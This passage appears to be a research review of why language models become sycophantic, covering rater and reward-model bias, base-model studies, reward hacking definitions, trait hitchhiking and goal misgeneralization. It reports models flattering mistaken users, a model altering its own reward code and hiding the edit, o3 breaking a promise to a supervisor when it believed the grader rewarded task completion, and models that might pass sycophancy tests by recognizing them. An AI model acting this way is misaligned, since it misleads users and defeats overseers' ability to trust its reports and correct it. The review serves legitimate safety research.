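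They then tested whether the measured preference predicted the effect of optimization. They divided the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreement or correction, and applied best-of-N sampling to a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the first set of prompts and fell on the second, as the theory predicts. Some match was likely, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the answers. But it sorted the prompts using other models' answers, so the result does show that a reward model's preference for agreement on a question can carry over from one model's answers to another's.

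### Whether the raters or the reward model are at fault

Optimization can amplify a preference for agreement only if the reward already has one. Shapira and colleagues argue that the right name for this fault depends on where the reward comes from. If a program checks the answers, for example by running unit tests on code, and the reward favours wrong answers, then somebody specified the check badly. In preference training, the reward model is supposed to reproduce raters' choices, so a preference for agreement reflects the raters. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is a feature of the preferences and not a failure of reward modelling.

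That conclusion depends on the theory's assumption that the reward model has unlimited data and can fit any pattern of choices. A real reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it could learn to reward agreement merely because users are usually right, even if no rater ever preferred a false answer. The 30–40% figure cannot rule this out because it comes from reward model scores, and nobody asked raters to compare the same answers.

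The misconception experiment comes closer, because people and a preference model judged the same pairs. Both usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably on harder misconceptions, as we would expect if the preference model had learned the raters' weaknesses fairly accurately. But people did not judge the plain corrections, where the preference model favoured sycophancy most strongly. If people had preferred the plain corrections, the preference model would have been at fault there.

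Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that raters may favour agreement because they find a supportive answer kinder to the user or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person certainly holds the belief. They predict that collecting ratings this way produces more sycophantic models than using independent raters. They have not tested this, but it could be tested fairly cheaply by asking users and independent raters to compare the same pairs of answers.

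The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is at least consistent with the conjecture, because people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are rating answers to their own prompts. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, reports that some of OpenAI's testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but users in a trial rated it well and OpenAI launched it. The use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was only one of several changes in the update, so the episode cannot show how much the users' own beliefs contributed.

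### Sycophancy before preference training

Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that pretrained models already tended to agree with a user's opinions, and that larger models did so more. If so, raters cannot be the origin of this tendency, because the models had it before anyone compared their answers.

The blogger nostalgebraist doubted this, since a base model's prompt didn't indicate that the assistant would share the user's views. In *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size* (nostalgebraist, 2023), the blogger put one of the same sets of questions, about research on language processing, to OpenAI's base models. The older davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time and the newer davinci-002 53.5%, where 50% means no tendency either way. Larger models were no more sycophantic. A reader at OpenAI ran the test on the base version of GPT-4 and got 56.7%. Two of OpenAI's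 later models, which had further training, were clearly sycophantic.

One of the original researchers suggested that the two analyses had scored the answers differently. When nostalgebraist tried the original scoring, the results hardly changed. Adding a phrase Anthropic had used at the end of its prompts made little difference either. Anthropic and OpenAI may have trained their base models on different kinds of text, but no one in the exchange established why the results differed.

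Newer studies use open models whose developers have released copies from several stages of training. Yang and colleagues tested three such models on SycEval, ELEPHANT and the opinion questions from Perez and colleagues. For SycEval, they counted only cases where a model abandoned a correct answer. The table gives each model's sycophancy score in percent.

| Benchmark | Model | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
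| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
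| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in another four. In every case, the score before preference training was already at least 92% of the later score. OLMo 3's agreement with opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, during reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, which came after preference training.

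Yang and colleagues also looked for a direction in each model's activations that correlated with sycophancy and measured how strongly the training data activated it. Average activation was fairly similar for the instruction data and the preference data, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many instruction examples. Within the preference data, the preferred answers activated the direction more strongly than the rejected ones for all three models. The preference data therefore leaned towards agreement, as the biased-preference account predicts, but training on it often did not increase sycophancy.

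### Why the stage depends on the test

A base model and its descendants can also differ in how sycophantic they look because the base model favors its answers less strongly. Yao and colleagues measured how far a model's answer was ahead of the one a user suggested, and how much the suggestion reduced that lead. A model changes its answer only when the reduction is larger than the lead. Post-training multiplied the lead by about 2 to 20, so a finished model might change its answer less often than its base model even if the user's opinion influenced both equally.

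They tested 13 model versions from five families. Much of the weight the base models gave to a claim in the prompt came from simply seeing the answer there. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. Perez and colleagues may have measured a similar tendency in their base models, and it seems too crude to count as a wish to please.

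Giving way in conversation developed differently. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that Yao and colleagues could test mostly kept their correct answers. Every later version gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, and this increase had already appeared by the end of instruction tuning. Preference training then made Tülu 3 give way less often and OLMo 2 more often.

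These results are hard to reconcile with the high SycEval scores for base models in the table. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, the base model of Tülu 3. It abandoned at most a fifth of its correct answers at any level of firmness in Yao and colleagues' study but scored 59% on SycEval. The difference in objections may explain much of the gap. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and read the model's choice from its probabilities for each option. SycEval uses a series of rebuttals that go on to offer reasons and citations, and a second model judges the replies. A base model might well continue a conversation differently when the user cites a source.

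*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), the largest study so far, examined 741 saved versions of models from 30 lineages, each of which leads from pre-training to one finished model. Huang and Cai gave each version a short moral story, such as one about someone putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves so that every version began from the same answer. They then measured how much more often each version dropped that verdict after the user disagreed than after a neutral remark.

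In most lineages, the model already gave way before instruction tuning or preference training, and the timing seemed to depend on the training data. For OLMo 3 7B, the difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points soon after its developers added instruction-style text to the later part of pre-training. For Apertus 8B, the difference stayed low until instruction tuning, when it rose from 10 to 27 points. The typical change from base model to finished model was only 11 points, with increases in some lineages and decreases in others.

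The average did not show changes in which questions caused a model to give way. Two finished models with the same base often gave way on different questions. After a user disagreed about the peanuts, the probability that one descendant of Llama 3.1 8B would change its verdict rose from 12% to 94%, while for another it rose from 49% to 60%. For models that had been through instruction tuning, Huang and Cai could predict a good part of the final pattern from the version after that stage, and most of it from the version after preference training. Some of this is unsurprising, since preference training is often the last stage that changes a model much. Still, a small change in the average is poor evidence that preference training did little.

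### What remains of the claim

The formula from Shapira and colleagues is consistent with sycophancy that begins before preference training, and even requires some, because training can't amplify agreement in a model that never agrees. It is also consistent with a small change in average sycophancy, since the reward models they tested favoured agreement on only 30–40% of prompts. If sycophancy did not rise on those prompts during preference training, that would be evidence against the formula. Researchers could check this on the open models by measuring the reward and the change in behaviour for the same questions, but none of these studies measured both.

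The newer results are evidence against the stronger claim that raters' preferences are the main cause of sycophancy. In the open models, instruction tuning or pre-training data usually mattered more. But these models are small, and a company that trains heavily on its users' approval could get a much larger effect from preferences, as OpenAI seems to have done in 2025.

Raters may also have influenced the earlier stages indirectly. According to Yang and colleagues, developers used leading commercial models to write a sizeable part of the instruction data, and those models had already been through preference training. If one company's raters liked agreement, another developer could copy the result without collecting any comparisons. Web text from 2023 onwards also includes many conversations with ChatGPT, which was trained on human feedback, so recent base models could have learned some sycophancy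 from it. These conversations cannot explain what Perez and colleagues found in 2022, when there was little such text. As a first check, Yang and colleagues scored a separate set of human preferences and found that it activated the sycophancy direction less than the instruction data did, but a single dataset is weak evidence about the private data behind commercial models.

Better comparisons could still reduce sycophancy that began elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues observed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning started, and that a preference model strongly opposed to sycophancy should have trained it out. Only preventing preference training from adding sycophancy would achieve less. OLMo 3 scored 60.5% on SycEval after instruction tuning and 63.8% after preference training, so a penalty that prevented all of that increase would have lowered the final score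 by about three points, to 60.5%.

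## Sycophancy as reward hacking

Subtracting a penalty for agreement makes sense if a model agrees with users because agreement has scored well. Many researchers would call such agreement reward hacking, but they use the term in two ways. The broad meaning covers any high-scoring behaviour the model's designers did not intend, whatever happens inside the model. In the narrow meaning, the model tries to satisfy whatever grades it, so it flatters users only as long as it expects flattery to score well.

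The difference matters for predicting what else the model will do. A model that has only picked up a habit of agreeing might be honest in every other respect, but one that tries to get a high score from its grader might also cheat on coding tests or falsify a report, because these behaviors would have the same cause as its sycophancy.

### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare the true reward, which measures what the designers want, with a proxy, which is the reward that training uses. If J is the average total reward that a policy earns, the two rewards are hackable when there are policies A and B such that

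J_true(A) < J_true(B) and J_proxy(A) > J_proxy(B)

In other words, the proxy ranks A above B and the true reward ranks B above A.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all of which matter equally to the owner. If the owner rewards the robot only for the attic, the proxy reward is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns 1 point and cleaning the other two rooms earns none, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, the proxy never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the owner, so leaving something out of a reward is sometimes harmless.

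The definition applies to a chatbot in the same way. Suppose users are wrong in 20 of every 100 conversations, and the developer rewards the model for each thumbs-up. Users give a thumbs-up to every answer that agrees with them and to half of the answers that don't.

| Policy | Correct answers | Thumbs-up ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: always agrees with the user | 80 | 100 |
| B: always answers correctly | 100 | 90 |

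The developer wants B, but training on the ratings would favour A.

The definition requires only that such a pair of policies exists, not that training will ever move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues chose this strict standard because reinforcement learning is hard to predict. They proved that if a policy can choose actions with any probabilities, two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies in the same order or one of them ranks all policies equally. Almost every reward model is therefore hackable, so knowing that a particular one is hackable does little to explain why a model flatters.

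Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The definition applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward in the behaviour of a reference policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

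On this definition, whether a thoroughly sycophantic model counts as a case of reward hacking depends on how accurate it was before training. In the example, always agreeing earns the most thumbs-up ratings and gives 80 correct answers. Training on the ratings would count as reward hacking if the starting model gave 90 correct answers, but not if it gave only 70, even though the finished model would still endorse every false claim a user made.

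### How easily sycophancy fits the broad meaning

Few researchers apply either formal definition when they classify sycophancy. The survey by Wang and colleagues uses a looser one, in which training hacks the reward when it makes a model favour outputs that score well on the proxy but are worse by the true objective. The survey divides reward hacking into four levels:

- **Surface features:** sycophancy, long-windedness, excessive politeness and formatting tricks
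- **Shortcuts in reasoning:** fabricated reasoning and memorized patterns
- **The evaluator:** exploiting a judge's blind spots or concealing errors from it
- **The environment:** rewriting tests or tampering with the reward itself

Sycophancy belongs with the surface features because agreement can correlate with a high score without making an answer any better.

Under this definition, sycophancy counts as reward hacking whether the raters liked agreement or the reward model learned to reward it by mistake. A developer who knows only that the problem is reward hacking therefore can't tell whether to improve the comparisons or the reward model.

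Even the broad meaning of reward hacking doesn't cover every case of sycophancy. The reward models that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested gave corrections higher average scores than agreement on 60–70% of prompts. A model that agrees with a mistaken user on one of those prompts usually gets less reward than it would for correcting them. The term also can't explain why some base models give weight to a user's claim, because base models haven't yet been trained with rewards.

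Wang and colleagues also make the stronger claim that learning shortcuts can lead a model to treat its evaluator as something separate from the task, and that harmless-looking habits can then escalate into deception and tampering. That would make sycophancy an early sign of reward hacking in the narrow sense. This claim is empirical, and a model could meet every version of the broad definition without developing this way.

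### Sycophancy under a correct reward

Sycophancy can also grow when the reward measures exactly what the designers want. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. In one prompt, the model had to calculate (36 + 22) × 6 and was told that another person had suggested D. The model earned a reward only for the correct answer, whether or not it matched the suggestion. The suggestions were correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the training run.

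The researchers then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. They measured how much more often a model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt suggested it than when the prompt suggested a different wrong answer. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. The effect was close to zero for models trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time, and for models trained without suggestions.

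The questions had four options, so a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. At 50%, copying the suggestion is right twice as often as guessing, and copying may be easier than multiplying for a model this small. The reward therefore reinforced copying only because copying often produced correct answers.

Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking and distinguish it from reward hacking because the reward had no flaw to exploit. They compare it to the silver foxes that Dmitry Belyaev bred only for tameness, which also developed floppy ears within a few generations. Someone who uses the broad meaning could still call the copying reward hacking, because the designers intended the model to do the arithmetic. The definition from Skalse and colleagues excludes it, because that definition requires the training reward and the true reward to rank two policies in opposite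 orders, and here they are the same reward. The copying also resembles goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns the wrong goal from correct rewards.

To track how such traits spread, the researchers used the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a trait that anyone can judge from the answer alone, such as agreement with the user, it is

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

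Here s is an answer's score for the trait, and ω is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The covariance is positive when training tends to favour answers that show the trait. The researchers estimated the covariance at each step and added up the estimates. Averaged over three runs, the total was within about 0.03 of the change they measured directly.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's formula for the change in agreement is the special case of this equation where s is 1 for agreement and 0 for correction.

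Because the equation describes any change of this kind, it cannot identify the cause. Agreement might spread because the reward model scores agreement itself highly, or because agreement tends to accompany correct answers, which the reward model scores highly. A developer could separate these possibilities by using the reward model to score pairs of answers that are equally correct and differ only in whether they agree with the user.

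### From flattery to altering the reward

If sycophancy and more serious reward hacking share a cause, teaching a model one should make the other more likely. Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2024 by training a model on a sequence of tasks, each of which gave it a chance to cheat (summarized in Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge*, 2024). The model could earn reward in the earliest task by echoing a user's political views, and in a later one by altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. They then gave the model access to a copy of its own code, including the part that calculated its reward, but did not train it on that task.

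The model altered its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 700, and in seven of them it also hid the change. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to alter its reward in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers then retrained a model to stop being sycophantic. This substantially reduced how often it altered its reward, but it still did so more often than a model that had never been through the sequence. Adding ordinary harmlessness training made no significant difference.

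Retraining the model against flattery also reduced tampering, which is better evidence for a shared cause than the increase in tampering. That increase could have come mostly from the checklist task, which is much more like editing a reward than flattery is. But the retraining may have taught the model to be more honest in general, which would reduce both behaviours without showing that one had led to the other.

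Whether the model was seeking reward is also disputable. Anthropic calls this "reward-seeking behavior". In support of that reading, the researchers had told the model that it was in training, the edit would have raised its score, and the model sometimes hid what it had done. But earlier tasks had rewarded it for altering a file to look more successful, and it could have extended that habit to the next file without seeking reward. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by telling the model that the file no longer affected its reward and checking whether it still edited the file.

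The setup was also artificial, because the researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty and gave the model a private place to plan. Even then, tampering was rare. Anthropic drew no conclusion about how often models in everyday use would tamper.

In another experiment, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit some known biases of reward models, then tested it on biases it had not been trained to exploit. They used synthetic documents to teach the model what reward models prefer, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that it then behaved accordingly. So a single belief about what earns reward can produce many otherwise unrelated habits, and flattery could be one of them. But the researchers gave the model this belief, so the experiment cannot show that ordinary sycophantic models have a similar one.

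Good behaviour may also spread from one area to another. OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction into a model's reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including ones on sycophancy, reward hacking and deception, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models broadly safer and harder to manipulate*. A link between these failures would help explain the result, but training for truthfulness directly discourages both flattery and cheating, so both could improve even if they arose separately.

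### Pleasing the user or the grader

The narrow meaning is hard to test because a model whose goal is to help behaves the same as one whose goal is a high score whenever helping scores well. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about their graders. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, a scorer in a test, or a monitor of the model in use.

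Their blog post on the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives a simple example. A user asked a late training version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model might skip difficult coding tests out of habit, without considering what the grader rewards. Another might think about its grader constantly and still behave well, because it expects good behaviour to score highly. The narrow meaning also covers several motives. Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that researchers have not defined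 the category carefully enough, and that motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

To measure reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained models on them. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite. In another set, the preferences were reversed. They trained one copy of the model on each set and compared how often the copies used a given style:

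grader gap = (rate of the style when the grader prefers it) − (rate when the user prefers it)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The two preferences have to conflict because, when the researchers described only one party's preference, models often inferred that everyone else shared it. A model might then have adopted the grader's style to please the user.

They checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had trained one version to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. For instance, when choosing how to build lists, the grader-pleasing version favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points.

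The user-pleasing model did less well. Averaged across three features of coding style, it slightly favoured the grader over users on the other three sets of tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, and training had shifted it towards users, but not enough to reverse that preference. So a developer who finds that a model tries to please users cannot assume that it will put users first when it believes the grader prefers something else.

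Højmark and colleagues then tested four versions of o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. How much they favoured one of those other parties over another, such as users over leadership, changed comparatively little. Training therefore mainly increased the model's sensitivity to the grader.

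The same happened when the choice involved honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but could finish the job only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise after learning what the grader rewards. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader rewards.

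| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Both figures for the early version were well below its rate before it saw any documents, probably because the documents had drawn attention to honesty. Comparing the two columns is therefore more informative than reading either one alone.

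Models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks also sided more with the grader. When the choice was how to build lists, the average gap was 33 points in the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheated. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. These results support a link between reward hacking and reward-seeking, though the strength of the link varies from model to model.

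There is also some evidence from commercial models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 increasingly represented its grader as training went on, and that steering against this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. The drop in reward suggests that the representation had been helping the model score well, unless the steering also disrupted something else.

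None of these experiments measured flattery. In *measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, Højmark and colleagues limited their claims to coding, where tests make it obvious what earns reward. They suggested that a model might think about graders on coding tasks but rely on rules of thumb for satisfying users in ordinary chat. In an online discussion of the paper, someone who appears to be one of the researchers agreed that the method could measure sycophancy but said the team had not explored this.

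Researchers could test whether a chatbot's sycophancy is directed at graders or users by teaching one copy that graders reward blunt corrections while users want agreement, and another copy the reverse. If the first copy corrected mistaken users much more often than the second, the chatbot would be optimizing for what graders reward. If the first copy agreed more often, the chatbot would be optimizing for what users want. If the two behaved alike, its sycophancy would probably be a habit that didn't depend on its beliefs about either group.

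A developer needs to know whether a sycophantic model aims to please the user or the grader, because the two kinds of model would respond differently to a change in the grading. When the reward comes from thumbs-up ratings, the user is in effect the grader, so a model can please both with the same answer. Suppose the developer then adds a grader that penalizes flattery. A model that aims to please users would keep flattering them until training weakened the tendency. A model that aims to please the grader could stop as soon as it learned about the new grader, and start again wherever it thought that only users' ratings counted. It might also pass a test for sycophancy by recognizing the test.

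In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 result on OLMo 3, an open model chosen because its developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers (RLVR). vigji did not find the effect. Yang and colleagues had found that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions 11.7 points more often after the same training stage. Together, the results suggest that a model can become more sycophantic without becoming more reward-seeking. However, one failed replication from a training course is limited evidence for this, and the two studies used very different tests.

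### Why reward-seeking might spread

OLMo 3 and o3 may have differed because their developers trained them differently. Researchers have begun to build mathematical models of which traits training spreads, and these models give some idea of when to expect a habit of agreement and when to expect reward-seeking.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one of the simplest ways to predict how a behaviour will change during reinforcement learning, using only how common the behaviour is after instruction tuning and how far its rewards exceed those of the alternatives. Beam's developers took the idea from population genetics and compared predicted with actual gains in reward across 318 training runs. On this view, a model that often agrees with users before reinforcement learning will agree more afterwards, even if agreement earns only slightly more reward than the alternatives. A rare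 behaviour needs a larger reward advantage or more training to become as common.

Reward-seeking probably starts out rare, but it can be rewarded in many kinds of task. Agreeing with users brings no reward on a coding problem where no user has expressed an opinion, whereas working out what the grader rewards could help with coding, mathematics and chat. As a simplified example, suppose training has 12 equal blocks, each of which doubles the weight of any strategy rewarded in it, and agreeing starts out 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking.

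| Training | Blocks of chat | Final weight of agreeing | Final weight of reward-seeking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat and one other kind of task | 6 | 64,000 | 4,096 |
| Chat and 11 other kinds of task | 1 | 2,000 | 4,096 |

With the same amount of training, reward-seeking overtakes agreement when the training is more varied. The example assumes that a model that learns to seek reward in one kind of task will do so in all others, which may not be true.

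The blog post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion using its own toy model. In that model, enough extra variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominate even if it starts out less likely.

In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a more general framework called trait selection decomposition. According to Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), it measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team checked it on several reinforcement learning setups. They argue that these measurements give researchers a shared way to test ideas about how traits spread, most of which have so far been qualitative. Researchers could use the framework to check whether more varied training favours reward-seeking.

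If the toy model in *Physics of RL* is right about the effect of task variety, a model's other training tasks partly determine whether it flatters users from habit or to earn reward. A chatbot trained mostly on conversations has more opportunity to acquire a specific habit of agreeing, whereas adding hundreds of kinds of graded task gives it more opportunity to learn to look for the grader.

Reward-seeking also makes sycophancy harder to fix by adding conversations in which users are wrong and rewarding the model for correcting them. This training should weaken a habit of agreeing, because agreement would no longer be rewarded in those conversations. But a model that works out what each grader will reward would also correct those users and receive full reward, so the new conversations would do nothing to discourage it from seeking reward.

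## Sycophancy as goal misgeneralization

Adding conversations in which users are wrong is also the standard remedy for goal misgeneralization. If sycophancy is a case of it, correcting the raters or the reward model will not fix it, because the training rewards were already right.

### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. In the best known, an agent learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which it had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, the only reward in the game, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

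Getting the coin and going right had earned the same rewards in training, and going right was probably easier to learn. In another test, the researchers let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. It kept going right in all 114 trials, so its goal was closer to "move right" than to "reach the wall". But the critic, the part of the system that predicts future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so even this simple agent did not have one clearly defined wrong goal.

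A model that has learned the wrong goal can still succeed often. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Similarly, a chatbot that always agrees with its users will look fairly accurate if most of them are right.

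### What a case must satisfy

Langosco and colleagues wanted to separate an agent that pursues the wrong goal from one that has simply stopped working. Their definition compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over possible fixed rules d

Each η is the probability assigned to a goal or rule in advance. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new situation and its paths are, on average, more probable if it is pursuing a goal than if it is following a rule. In a small grid world, the calculated probability that an agent was pursuing some goal was above 99.9% for one that headed for the goal's old position and about 7% for one that got stuck. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, so nobody could apply it directly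 to a chatbot.

Shah and colleagues use looser conditions that can cover language models:

- The feedback during training was correct.
- The model behaves well in training and badly in some new situation.
- It keeps its abilities in the new situation.
- Its behaviour there fits some other goal, which it achieves nearly as well as possible.

The last condition does not require the model to want anything or to represent a goal internally. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt for the language model Gopher contained ten dialogues about evaluating expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6, each with two unknowns. When then asked for 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?" Its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

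*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why it matters whether a model has lost its abilities or is pursuing the wrong goal. Better predictions about the world would help an incompetent agent, but they could also help an agent with the wrong goal pursue it more effectively. By the same logic, a sycophantic model that became better at inferring what users believe might flatter them more.

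### Whether sycophancy qualifies

Factual sycophancy easily meets the last two conditions. A model that says 18 − 12 is 5 only when the user believes it can still subtract, and its answers fit the goal of agreeing. It is less clear that the training feedback was correct, because Sharma and colleagues found that raters sometimes preferred agreement to a correct answer.

Shah and colleagues met the same difficulty with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Training may have included few harmful questions, in which case "give an informative answer" would have been the right goal for almost every training question. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have preferred the harmful answer. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had been inconsistent. Shah and colleagues left the case undecided.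 Most cases of sycophancy can't be settled either without the private preference data used to train commercial chatbots.

Langosco and colleagues note that behaviour that exploits a faulty reward still scores highly on that reward, whereas misgeneralized behaviour scores poorly. A developer could test for this difference by using the reward model from training to score a sycophantic answer and a correction. If the correction scored higher, the model would be agreeing even though this lowered its reward, and it would be reasonable to suspect goal misgeneralization. The public reward models that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested favoured correction on most prompts, so such cases may be common, but those researchers did not train a chatbot against these reward models to find out.

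Very few primary studies classify sycophancy as goal misgeneralization, and none seems to argue the case at length. *Institutional AI* (2026) comes close by calling sycophancy a "learned objective proxy (approval-seeking)". But it attributes this objective to preference training that rewards agreement, and such feedback would be incorrect by Shah and colleagues' definition. Better candidates come from experiments in which the training examples did not obviously reward agreement.

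### Training models to be warm

The strongest of these candidates is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The researchers took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, containing 3,667 replies, and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite every reply in a warmer style while preserving its exact meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five models to imitate the warmer replies: two Llama models, one Mistral model, one Qwen model, and GPT-4o itself.

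The tests covered trivia, medical knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. Before warmth training, the models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the test. The researchers then added personal remarks or mistaken beliefs to the same questions. The table shows how many percentage points higher the warm models' error rates were than the originals'.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors |
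| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An emotion of any kind | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Apart from the smallest Llama, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics. They wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the 7.4 points only to 7.0.

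To check whether any retraining would have increased errors as much, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Instructing the original models to be warm also increased errors, but the increases were smaller and less consistent.

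If the rewritten replies were accurate, this looks a lot like CoinRun. The training examples taught the models warmth, but the models also became more willing to accept users' mistakes, which was not intended. But the researchers compared only 50 of the 3,667 rewritten replies with the originals, so they could have missed some in which GPT-4o softened a correction.

The goal of pleasing the user also explains these results less well than "move right" explains the CoinRun results. The warm models' error rate was 7.4 points higher even when the user had expressed no opinion to agree with. It was 11 points higher when the user expressed a mistaken belief, so only about 4 of those points are specific to sycophancy. The rest looks more like a general loss of accuracy, which could happen without any change of goal.

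*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes the explanation. It used controls trained on the same data and concluded that much of the damage came from a shift in the kind of text the models learned from, not from the warm rewriting. The cold models are evidence against that conclusion, since they learned from the same conversations without a similar loss. But a cold style might make models more accurate, which would hide damage from the conversations. The fairest comparison is with a model trained on the original, unaltered replies. The dispute is over how much of the damage warmth caused, since the same paper found that reinforcement learning for empathy also weakened factual recall and honesty about beliefs.

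Even if warmth was responsible, it isn't clear where the models learned to connect it with agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possibilities. The models could have picked up the connection from human writing, since people often soften the truth to be kind. Or they may have learned it during their developers' earlier post-training, if raters rewarded warmth over correctness, and the warmth training may then have strengthened it. In the second case, a correct final stage of training would have brought out the effects of incorrect feedback from an earlier one.

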